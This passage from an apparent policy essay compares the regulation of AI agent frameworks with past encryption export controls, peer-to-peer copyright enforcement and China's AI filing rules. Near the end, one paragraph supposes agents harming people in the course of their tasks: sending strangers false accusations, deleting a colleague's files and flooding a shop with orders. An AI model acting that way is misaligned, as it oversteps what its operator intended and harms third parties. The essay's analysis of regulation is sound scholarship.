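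An American law that required a licence to publish an agent framework would therefore face a serious challenge. OpenClaw's thousands of contributors read and discuss its source code, which is very close to the use the judges wanted to protect. But in 2001 another appeals court accepted that code was speech and still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs.

It is less clear whether the argument covers an open-weight model, because nobody reads billions of trained parameters to learn what their maker thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. That seems sensible, since the 1999 majority mainly faulted the procedure. A system with short deadlines, clear criteria and access to a court would have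 met most of the majority's objections.

The argument also protects publishing code much more than using it. A person who lets an agent write to strangers is not publishing the agent's code, and Bernstein could have won everything he asked for without affecting laws on how people use software. Prosecutors relied on a similar distinction in their case against a developer of Tornado Cash, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from.

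### What the rules achieved with companies

A software company had offices, customers and government contracts, so it could not post its products anonymously or release them from New Zealand. It needed export licences. In 1992 the industry and the government agreed on a faster licensing procedure for mass-market products with keys no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, values, and a 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many. Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, sold a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Many Americans also used the weaker version because it was easier to get.

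The shorter keys were weak even at the time. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with some 250 machines. As a compromise, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international version of its Notes software, but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The agency then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

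Companies complied with the controls, which had a large effect on ordinary users. Very few people ever encrypted their email with PGP, which was awkward to use, while millions used whatever encryption came with their browser. For an agency that wanted to read a lot of foreign traffic, weak default encryption was probably more useful than capturing every copy of PGP would have been.

The controls succeeded, but they also put American companies at a disadvantage. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign customers could often buy elsewhere what American companies could not sell them. The weakened code also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 security researchers found that an attacker could make many browsers and websites use an old export-strength key. More than a third of the web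 servers with valid certificates still accepted such keys, some 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

The government continued to penalise companies for exporting encryption after it had stopped pursuing published code. In 2014 the Commerce Department fined Wind River, a subsidiary of the chip maker Intel, $750,000 for exporting software with encryption without the necessary licences. The company had itself reported 55 such sales, worth about $2.9 million, to government customers and blacklisted organisations in countries including China and Russia. The same customers could have downloaded strong encryption for free, but Wind River's invoices, contracts and American parent company made it easier to penalise.

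### From licence to email

The government changed course in several steps. An executive order of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The order stated that encryption software was controlled because of what the software did, not because of any information in it, which was plainly a response to the lawsuits. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that lets an authorised third party obtain the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

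The larger reform came in January 2000, when programmers were allowed to publish encryption source code online after emailing the government a copy or the internet address. They didn't have to pay a fee or wait for a reply. Posting the code where anyone could download it also did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. In March 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for published code except non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published.

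| Period | Publishing encryption source code online | Selling an encryption product abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Until December 1996 | State Department licence | State Department licence, with a faster route for 40-bit products |
| December 1996 to January 2000 | Commerce Department licence | Commerce Department licence or review; easier terms for 56-bit products |
| January 2000 to March 2021 | An email to the government | Government review for many products; licence for some customers |
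| Since March 2021 | An email only for non-standard cryptography | Much the same as before, with less paperwork |

The email requirement is the closest the United States has come to registering open-source software. Volunteers could easily comply, and the government learned where the code was but gained no power over it. The government eventually decided that it did not need most of the emails.

### France restricted use as well

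American law restricted the export of encryption. France went further and restricted its use at home, which makes France a closer comparison for a government that wants to control who runs an agent. A 1990 law required anyone using encryption to keep messages secret to get authorisation from the state first. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption without this authorisation if an approved organisation held a copy of their keys.

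A French person who used PGP without authorisation was breaking the law. But anyone with an internet connection could get the program, and France has no well-known case of a private person punished just for using it. Suppliers were easier to control because they needed permission for their products. In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that the government would give up the system, since it had proved unworkable and left French companies exposed to espionage. Decrees that March allowed keys of up to 128 bits, and a 2004 law removed the restrictions on using encryption.

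The French authorities could tell that an email was encrypted if they intercepted it. A regulator of agents would lack this advantage, because a message from an agent looks like any other message from its operator's account.

### Published code and model weights under today's American rules

American export rules stop applying to most software once it is published. Software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. OpenClaw's code on GitHub meets this definition. Agent frameworks normally use standard encryption for their connections, so a person who publishes a fork probably does not even have to notify the government by email.

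The Commerce Department has already narrowed this exemption once. Since 2020, the rules have continued to apply to some files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online. Congress or the department could conceivably make a similar exception for certain agents, although the First Amendment argument would apply to it and copies abroad would remain.

The Biden administration chose not to make such an exception for open-weight models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export control on model weights, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The rule therefore covered only models that companies already guarded, and it had little practical effect even on those. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues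 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American companies' open-weight models are exempt from the federal review of new frontier models that Conner describes. If so, the review will not delay the models that a fully local setup relies on.

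Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint. The November rule that removed the control on weights added a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. This requirement may affect who can train the next open model, but it does not affect a person with one graphics card.

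### China's draft controls of October 2026

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and its government has publicly supported them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

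MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice issued on 16 October by China's commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. They concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The public could comment until 15 November.

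China's commerce ministry says that new open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, so an exporter could in most cases report a release and go ahead at once (Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). This resembles the notice that American publishers gave by email under the 2000 rules, except that a Chinese publisher of restricted technology would receive a licence, and the government could later begin to refuse such licences.

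China would ban the export of some technologies entirely. The ministry's examples include using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work. A general-purpose framework for sorting mail does not obviously belong in either group. The ministry says most entries have specific technical thresholds, so a Chinese developer would have to check them before a first release.

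Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it pass to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Like the old American licence application, the registration form suits a contract between companies, but an author who posts code publicly has no single recipient to name.

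China and the United States have taken opposite positions on access over the internet. China's commerce ministry says that foreigners' use of a restricted Chinese model through an API, app or website is not an export of the model's technology. Installing the model abroad would be an export, although an exporter using its own cloud there could get an automatic licence. The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's device. The draft therefore would not cut off foreign operators whose agents call a Chinese company's model, or those who have already downloaded an open model.

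The ministry presents the change as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of the competition with Washington. On either account, the change is meant to keep valuable or dangerous technology under Chinese control and has little to do with how private individuals use agents within China.

### An agent can lose its model

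The closest modern counterpart to the Zimmermann investigation involved a company and lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic regarded the weaknesses as minor and said other models shared them.

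The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters are common for sales of chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but none had been nearly this broad. The order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

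Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* adds that the company asked Amazon's cloud division to withdraw them for "all users in all regions". Download sites in the 1990s had the same difficulty telling Americans from foreigners, and resorted to asking users which they were. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department had lifted the restrictions on both models by the end of the month.

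The legal basis for the restrictions was doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Because the government withdrew the restrictions so soon, the episode is better evidence of what such an order can do than of whether it is lawful.

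Operators whose agents used Fable 5 immediately lost access to the model, though the framework, with its skills and memory, was still on their laptops. Investigating PGP's author could not have cut off its users in this way, because they had everything they needed on their own machines.

Operators could also easily avoid the effect, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models remained available. An order against one supplier therefore changes which model an agent uses and perhaps how capable it is. To stop agents in general, a government would need to bind all the important suppliers, including foreign ones. That would push more operators towards open-weight models, much as American export rules helped foreign makers of encryption.

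Agents also become outdated faster than encryption software. A copy of PGP from the mid-1990s could still protect a message years later, but an old agent falls behind as models improve and the mail and chat services it connects to change their interfaces. If a framework's developers stopped work under legal pressure, private copies would slowly become less useful, and less safe because nobody would be repairing them.

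### The three setups compared with encryption

A hosted agent resembles Netscape's browser more than PGP, because a company chooses the settings, most customers keep them, and the company has a lot to lose by breaking the law. If a government required hosts to make agents identify themselves in messages to strangers, most hosted agents would probably do so, just as most browsers abroad used 40-bit keys. Those keys were weak, and a badly chosen rule for agents could spread a harmful default just as widely.

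In the API setup, the framework is like PGP and the model is like a licensed product. A government can do little about the framework, but it can act on the model through its supplier. The June order shows that such action can be fast but crude, since it cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones, and Americans along with foreigners. A supplier could apply narrower conditions to the requests it receives, but it would need more time and clearer instructions than Anthropic had.

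The fully local setup is the closest parallel to PGP because the code and weights are already public, the operator needs no further permission, and American and Chinese export rules largely exempt what is already published. Export controls could at most delay the next model. They also apply only when something crosses a border, so even if they worked perfectly, they would not restrict a person who runs a domestic model at home. The French ban on cryptography did apply to people at home, but the police had no practical way to find them. Record companies could more easily find people who shared music through peer-to-peer software, because sharing a file exposed the user's internet address.

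## What enforcement against peer-to-peer software achieved

From 1999, record and film companies took legal action over peer-to-peer software, which lets people copy files directly from one another's computers. They sued the companies that ran the networks or distributed the programs, then tens of thousands of users, and later asked courts to make internet providers block websites. Prosecutors in Japan charged a programmer. These efforts closed some very popular services and frightened many people into sharing less for at least some months. File sharing continued on systems that no company ran, and the lasting decline in music piracy came as cheap licensed streaming spread.

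### Why a court could close Napster but not Gnutella or BitTorrent

Napster, which an American student wrote in 1999, kept an index of songs on its servers but not the songs themselves. When a user logged in, the program added the names of the songs on that user's computer to the index, which listed what was available at that moment. When someone searched for a song in the index, Napster's server sent back the internet address of a computer that had it, and the searcher's computer copied the song directly from that computer.

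Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit declined to hold Napster liable merely because people could use its system to infringe copyright. But the record industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could find such files in its index and block the users who offered them. The court held that Napster had to use this ability as fully as it could.

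The lower court then ordered Napster to block every song that the record companies identified by artist, title and file name. Users got past the first filter by changing the file names. Napster installed a second filter that recognised the recording itself, but the judge ordered the company to keep file transfers switched off until no listed songs got through. The appeals court upheld the order in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002). Napster never reopened in its original form. According to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, it had more than 26 million users at its peak in 2001, and all of them depended on Napster's servers.

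Two programmers at a subsidiary of America Online released Gnutella, a file-sharing program with no central index, in March 2000. Their employer withdrew it almost at once, but other programmers already had copies and wrote compatible software. A Gnutella program connects to a few other users' computers and sends them each search. Those computers check their own files and pass the search on to their neighbours, which do the same, until a counter in the message runs out. If every computer has four neighbours and the counter allows seven steps, one search can reach up to 4 + 12 + 36 + … + 2,916 = 4,372 computers. None of them has to belong to the company that distributes the program, and if some go offline, searches travel through the others.

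FastTrack, the technology behind the programs Kazaa and Grokster, sped up searches by using the faster home computers as temporary indexes. It was proprietary, and in February 2002 its owners locked out the users of Morpheus, another popular program, during a dispute with Morpheus's distributor. Morpheus moved to Gnutella, which had no owner who could lock users out.

BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, leaves searching to websites. A small torrent file lists the pieces of a film or album with a digital fingerprint for each, so a downloader can collect pieces from many strangers and check that each piece is genuine. At first, a server called a tracker had to connect the downloaders to one another. Courts could close trackers and the websites that listed torrents. From 2005, BitTorrent programs could also work without a tracker by spreading the list of participants across users'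 computers. Each computer stores a small part of the list and can direct a search to computers closer to the right part. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance, so finding an entry among ten million computers takes about two dozen steps at most.

The court ruled that Napster was liable because it could see and control what its users were doing. This gave programmers a good reason to build systems without that control, and later companies did so. A law that ties agent developers' duties to their control over users could have the same effect. For example, OpenClaw's daily update request lets the foundation warn operators about security problems, but a developer who feared liability could easily remove it.

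### Grokster, LimeWire and the limits of a remote switch

Grokster and StreamCast, the distributor of Morpheus, argued that they only gave away software and could not know what anyone copied with it. Two courts accepted this argument, relying on a 1984 decision that had protected Sony's video recorder because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a distributor is liable for users' infringements if it supplies a product in order to promote infringement and shows this purpose through clear statements or other active steps. Knowing that some users will infringe, or offering ordinary technical support or updates, is not enough to make a distributor liable.

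The two companies left plenty of evidence of their purpose. StreamCast aimed its advertising at Napster's users and counted how many songs by well-known artists were available through its software. Its chief technology officer wrote, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because a lawsuit would bring publicity. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as use of their programs grew. The Court treated the lack of a filter and the advertising income only as supporting evidence. Neither alone would have made the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses liable.

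Grokster closed that November and agreed to pay $50 million. LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, lasted longer, but in May 2010 a federal judge in New York found the company behind it liable under the same test. Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010) summarises the permanent injunction that followed in October. The company had to disable file sharing for existing users as well as new ones, offer everyone a tool for removing the program, and encourage people with old versions to upgrade. Any buyer of its assets had to accept the injunction too.

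LimeWire could disable many installed copies because recent versions accepted settings from the company's servers. Older versions had no such feature and continued to work. Within weeks, anonymous programmers released a "Pirate Edition". They had removed the remote settings and everything else that depended on the company, as MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* (2010) describes. The company obtained an order against the website that first offered it, but copies kept circulating. Users could also switch to FrostWire, a fork that volunteers had started in 2005 to protect LimeWire's open-source code.

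In May 2011 LimeWire and its former chief executive, Mark Gorton, agreed to pay the record companies $105 million. Kazaa had paid $115 million in 2006 (Pham, 2011, *LimeWire and its former chief executive pay music labels $105 million*). Such sums probably deterred investors more than hobbyists, who could not have paid them.

LimeWire's closure seems to have reduced file sharing. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* reports that 9% of American internet users used a peer-to-peer service in the last quarter of 2010, down from 12% in the previous quarter and 16% three years earlier. These estimates came from a survey of 5,549 people, according to TechSpot's *Just 9% of US internet users were P2P music pirates*. Complete Music Update's *Did LimeWire's demise result in an instant fall in file-sharing?* (2011) cautions that the drop could partly continue an existing trend. But the share fell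 by four points over the eleven quarters before the closure, then by three points in a single quarter. Some users switched programs, and the proportion of music file-sharers who used FrostWire rose from 10% to 21%.

A court could likewise order the OpenClaw Foundation to publish an update that disabled a function, and operators who had turned on automatic updates would receive it. The LimeWire case suggests that other operators would keep old versions and somebody would soon publish a fork without the update.

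### Isamu Kaneko and Winny

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released the first trial version of Winny in May 2002 to test whether a file-sharing program could be both efficient and anonymous. He gave it away on his website, improved it in response to users' comments, and told them not to exchange illegal files. In September 2003, one man used Winny to offer 25 video games, and another used it to offer two films. The police arrested both men, and in May 2004 they arrested Kaneko too.

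The Japan Times' *Absurd arrest rectified* (2011) follows the case through three courts. In December 2006 the Kyoto District Court fined Kaneko 1.5 million yen (about $13,000) for helping the two men, because he had kept offering Winny while knowing how people used it. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in October 2009, ruling that providing such a program could be a crime only if the provider recommended it solely or mainly for illegal use.

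In December 2011 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to one, but rejected the High Court's reasoning. Its *Decision concerning the case in which the accused was prosecuted for accessoryship* (2011) sets out two situations in which a developer aids infringement by releasing software. In the first, the developer knows of and accepts a specific and immediate risk of an infringement, which then takes place. In the second, more than an exceptional few users are highly likely to infringe, and the developer knows and accepts this.

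The court thought that Winny's use reached this level, since about 40% of the files on the network were probably copyrighted works shared without permission. The district court had put the figure above 90%, according to *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case* (Shimada, 2012). But the majority found that the prosecution had not proved Kaneko knew misuse was so widespread, even though he had downloaded many such files himself and had read magazine articles that described Winny as safe from the police. Judge Otani accepted the test but thought Kaneko had known enough to be guilty.

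The majority set a high standard for a practical reason. Developers often release unfinished software to the public for free and improve it with users' help, which the court considered a sensible way to work. If authors became criminals whenever they knew that somebody might misuse a program, many would stop publishing. OpenClaw developed in the same way. An author who warns users and has no evidence of widespread crime would have a good defence under this test, but not one who kept distributing a fork after learning that most people used it for fraud.

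The case ended more than seven years after Kaneko's arrest, and he died in 2013. The prosecution also harmed Winny's users. Viruses spread through the network and published private files from infected computers, including police and military documents. When researchers found a security flaw in Winny itself in 2006, Kaneko said he could not release a fix because of the case against him. The government advised people to stop using the program, but hundreds of thousands continued to use it with nobody maintaining it.

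### Lawsuits against users in the United States

On 8 September 2003 the American record industry sued 261 people for sharing music. EFF (2008), the digital rights group that had supported Bernstein, opposed the campaign and documented its first five years. The industry's investigators used the same programs as other users to search for their companies' songs and record the internet addresses of computers that offered them. But only the internet provider knew which customer had used an address.

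At first the record industry could demand names from internet providers without filing a lawsuit. An appeals court ended this in December 2003. The record companies then sued unnamed defendants and asked judges to order the providers to identify them. They sued 5,460 people in 2004 alone. Most defendants settled for $3,000 to $11,000, since a lawyer would usually have cost more. Some had done nothing. The industry accused a grandmother with a Macintosh of using a program that ran only on Windows, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. Jammie Thomas, a mother in Minnesota who refused to settle, was eventually ordered to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

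The recording industry announced in December 2008 that it would stop suing users, after about 35,000 lawsuits by the International Documentary Association's count. Techdirt's *RIAA Spent $17.6 Million In Lawsuits… To Get $391,000 In Settlements?* (2010) calculated from tax documents that the industry's association spent more than $64 million on lawyers and investigators from 2006 to 2008 and recovered about $1.4 million. The association replied, in the ABA Journal's *$17M for Legal Fees Is Money Well Spent, RIAA Says*, that the fees also paid for other work, such as advice on legislation and cases against companies, and that some settlements went straight to the record companies. This is a fair objection. Comparing fees with settlements also cannot measure whether the lawsuits deterred people, which was another of the association's aims.

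People did react to the threats. In telephone surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% that winter, then rose to 22% by early 2005. Some respondents may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. Traffic measurements avoid this problem but can also be hard to interpret. Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reports that visits to Morpheus fell by 15% in the week ending 6 July 2003, soon after the industry had announced its plans, but the Independence Day holiday that week may also have reduced traffic.

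A survey by the market research company NPD Group found that 49% of users aged 13 to 25 named lawsuits as a primary reason for giving up peer-to-peer software. The record industry later submitted the survey to American copyright authorities. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (2008), Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that such answers come from people who quit and do not show what they did afterwards. He suspected that some had begun to copy music among friends, where investigators could not see them.

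For *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues tracked the files that more than 2,000 people offered online, which gives better evidence than asking people what they share. The industry had said it would sue people with large collections first, and they cut back more sharply than people who shared little. Plenty of music still remained available, because one willing sharer can supply a song to thousands of others even when most sharers have been frightened off.

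### Sweden's 2009 law and the HADOPI warnings

On 1 April 2009, Sweden began letting copyright owners ask a court for the name behind an internet address. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Swedish internet traffic and music sales with those in Norway and Finland, which had not changed their laws. They estimated that the law reduced Swedish traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% during the first six months. After that, both effects almost disappeared. They thought the likely reason was weak enforcement, since people had expected lawsuits and saw very few. The streaming service Spotify had launched in all three countries the previous autumn, so it cannot easily explain the temporary difference between them.

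France relied on warnings. A 2009 law created an agency, HADOPI, and copyright owners sent it the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers. The agency emailed the subscriber, and sent another email and a registered letter if it received a second report within six months. After a third report, it could refer the case to a prosecutor. A judge could then fine the subscriber up to €1,500 for failing to secure the connection and, until 2013, could also suspend internet access for up to a month. In its first decade, the agency sent more than ten million warnings and cost the state about €82 million, while the fines came to about €87,000.

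Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues compared the four largest record companies' iTunes sales in France with those in a group of other European countries. They estimated that the French law increased sales of songs by 22.5% and of albums by 25%. Sales rose most in often-pirated genres, such as rap, which supports their explanation. But the rise began in spring 2009, when the French media were debating the law. The first warnings did not go out until October 2010, so publicity about the penalty, rather than the penalty itself, must have caused the rise.

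According to a survey of 2,000 French internet users, however, HADOPI neither persuaded people to stop pirating nor reduced how much the remaining pirates took. The law covered only peer-to-peer software, so users could switch to illegal streaming or download sites. Both findings can be true if some people bought more music without giving up piracy, but neither shows that ten million letters changed the habits of the most committed users.

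### Blocking The Pirate Bay

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish website founded in 2003, became the best-known place to find torrents. Swedish police seized its servers in May 2006, but it returned within days. In 2009 a court in Stockholm sentenced four men connected with the site to a year in prison each. An appeals court later shortened the terms for three of them and raised the damages to 46 million kronor (about $7 million). The site stayed online, and in 2012 it replaced most of its torrent files with magnet links, short codes that a BitTorrent program uses to find other people sharing a file. Its entire index was then small enough for anyone to keep a copy on a memory stick.

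Internet providers were easier to deal with because they had offices in every country and obeyed court orders. In the spring of 2012, the High Court in London ordered the main British providers to block The Pirate Bay. A provider can block a site by refusing to look up its name or to connect customers to its address. Users can get around a block by using another website that relays the pages, or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere. Data from one British provider showed that peer-to-peer traffic returned almost to its earlier level within about a week.

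Danaher and Smith, with two other economists, later used records of British consumers' web browsing to compare three rounds of blocking. They checked whether frequent users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than other people did. After the block on The Pirate Bay alone, its users went to other pirate sites or used VPNs, and did not visit legal services more often. Providers blocked 19 major sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014, and these broader blocks increased former users' visits to paid streaming services by roughly 7% to 12%. Blocking dozens of sites at once made it harder to find a replacement, so some people paid instead.

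The Carnegie Mellon University research centre behind several of these studies has received funding from the American film industry's association, which is a reason to examine their designs carefully. However, the finding on The Pirate Bay was not the one the industry wanted. Using surveys and measurements of BitTorrent traffic, Dutch researchers also found that blocking the site in the Netherlands had no lasting effect. A court in The Hague lifted the Dutch block in 2014, partly because it did not work, but providers had to restore it three years later.

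American copyright owners also tried to make internet providers pay for their customers' infringements. In 2019 a jury ordered the provider Cox to pay $1 billion because it had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court rejected this basis for liability in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A company is now liable for contributing to others' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The research service expects the decision to also protect AI companies when users infringe copyright with their tools.

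### Did streaming do more than enforcement?

Music piracy in Norway collapsed before the country strengthened its law. According to surveys by the pollster Ipsos, Norwegians illegally copied almost 1.2 billion songs in 2008 and 210 million in 2012. The new law took effect in July 2013. By then, Norwegians could listen to nearly any song through a monthly subscription, or for free with advertisements.

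Other evidence also suggests that legal supply affects piracy. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that every 47 additional streams on Spotify replaced one illegally downloaded song. Danaher and Smith found that when the American broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% compared with other networks' programmes, although the risk of punishment had not changed.

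Film and television have followed a different course from music. One music subscription includes almost everything, while viewers now need several services to see the most popular series. MUSO, which sells anti-piracy services, counted 130 billion visits to piracy websites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024, even though blocking had become much more common by then.

Enforcement and licensed services probably made each other more effective. The British users who gave up on blocked sites could switch to a paid service only because one existed, and a paid service attracts more customers when the free alternatives are unreliable. For music, though, the sequence of events in Norway and the short-lived effect in Sweden suggest that the legal alternative mattered more than enforcement.

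Governments could apply this to agents by making a safe version easy to choose. Most operators want help with tasks such as sorting mail and have little interest in maintaining software. If a hosted agent with sensible limits were cheap and convenient, many would prefer it to running a fork at home. It would not attract people who run a local agent to keep their data private or to do things a company would refuse.

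### What carries over to agents

Each target of the copyright campaigns has a counterpart among the parties involved in running an agent, but the match is never exact.

| Target then | Closest counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Napster, which ran the index | Cloud host or model supplier | The operator can often change supplier and keep the agent |
| LimeWire, which distributed the program | OpenClaw Foundation | The foundation can change installed copies only through updates that operators accept |
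| Kaneko, who wrote Winny | Steinberger, or the author of a fork | Thousands of contributors could carry on without either |
| People who shared files | Operators | An agent does not have to announce itself to strangers |
| Internet providers, which blocked websites | The same providers, blocking sites that offer agents or models | One download is enough for long use, while a pirate needs another for each film |

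Like Napster, a hosted agent depends on a company's servers, so a court order to the host can stop it at once. In the API setup, the model supplier has similar power, but the operator can do as Morpheus did in 2002 and connect the same program to something else. The British blocking study is further evidence that such orders have little effect unless they cover many suppliers at once. A fully local agent is even harder to reach than BitTorrent because it can sort files or write documents without contacting anyone, whereas a BitTorrent user has to connect to strangers to get anything.

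File-sharing was also easier to detect. An investigator who found a computer offering a song had an address to trace and evidence that its user had broken the law. A scan for badly secured OpenClaw installations also produces addresses, but running an agent is legal in most places, so an address alone is not evidence of an offence.

Copyright owners had strong reasons to pay for this work. A few large companies owned most of the popular music and could see their sales falling. Hughes and Smith (2024), in *Copyright Professors and Economists*, count 35 peer-reviewed studies of how infringement affected sales of music, films, books and television. The first used CD sales from 1994 to 1998 and put the loss at about 6.6%. Economists had sales figures to work with but disagreed about the size of the damage, and a well-known 2007 study found an effect on music sales close to zero. American law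 also lets copyright owners claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

No single group has as much reason to pursue harm from agents as the record companies had to pursue file sharing. One agent might send a stranger a false accusation, another might delete a colleague's files, and a third might place a hundred orders with a small shop and cancel them. The victims do not know one another, and each may have lost too little to hire a lawyer. They may not realise that an agent was responsible. Banks and large online shops lose enough to investigate, but they would pursue only their own losses. For most other harm, the state would have to pay for the kind of investigators that the record companies hired themselves.

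A government would also need a way to identify operators. HADOPI could write to millions of people because copyright owners supplied IP addresses and internet providers could match them to names. No authority has a comparable list of people who run agents. To create one, a government would have to require operators, or the companies that serve them, to register.

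## Registration and filing

China has the most extensive registration system for AI services, but a person who runs an agent only for themselves does not have to register it. The system covers services offered to the public, so it applies to private operators mainly when they let strangers use their agents. In 2026 China also began to set up digital identities for agents. These are voluntary so far and would matter to a private operator only if apps, websites and other agents began to block agents without one.

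### How a company files an AI service

China's filing system is based on three sets of rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed, took effect in March 2022. Rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for producing text, images, sound or video with AI, followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. All three require a provider to file if its service has "public opinion" properties or a capacity for "social mobilisation".

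These phrases come from 2018 rules on security assessments. The rules cover forums, chat groups, public accounts, live streams, mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could move people to take part in a particular activity. Almost any chatbot open to the public fits this description, but a tool that predicts faults in factory machines probably does not.

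A company in Hangzhou, for example, has to file twice to offer the public an agent built on its own model, once with the central CAC for the algorithm and once with the provincial office for the generative AI service (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

The algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. The company uses an online system to submit its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. Under the 2022 rules it can file up to ten working days after the service starts, and the authorities have 30 working days to process a complete application. The company must then display its filing number.

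The generative AI filing is in practice a licence application, because a service must pass tests before its launch, whereas filing in Chinese administrative law normally means notifying an authority. The company submits an application form, a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical document from 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, required at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The provincial office runs its own tests and sends the case on to the central CAC.

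A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local CAC office, which is a separate and lighter procedure.

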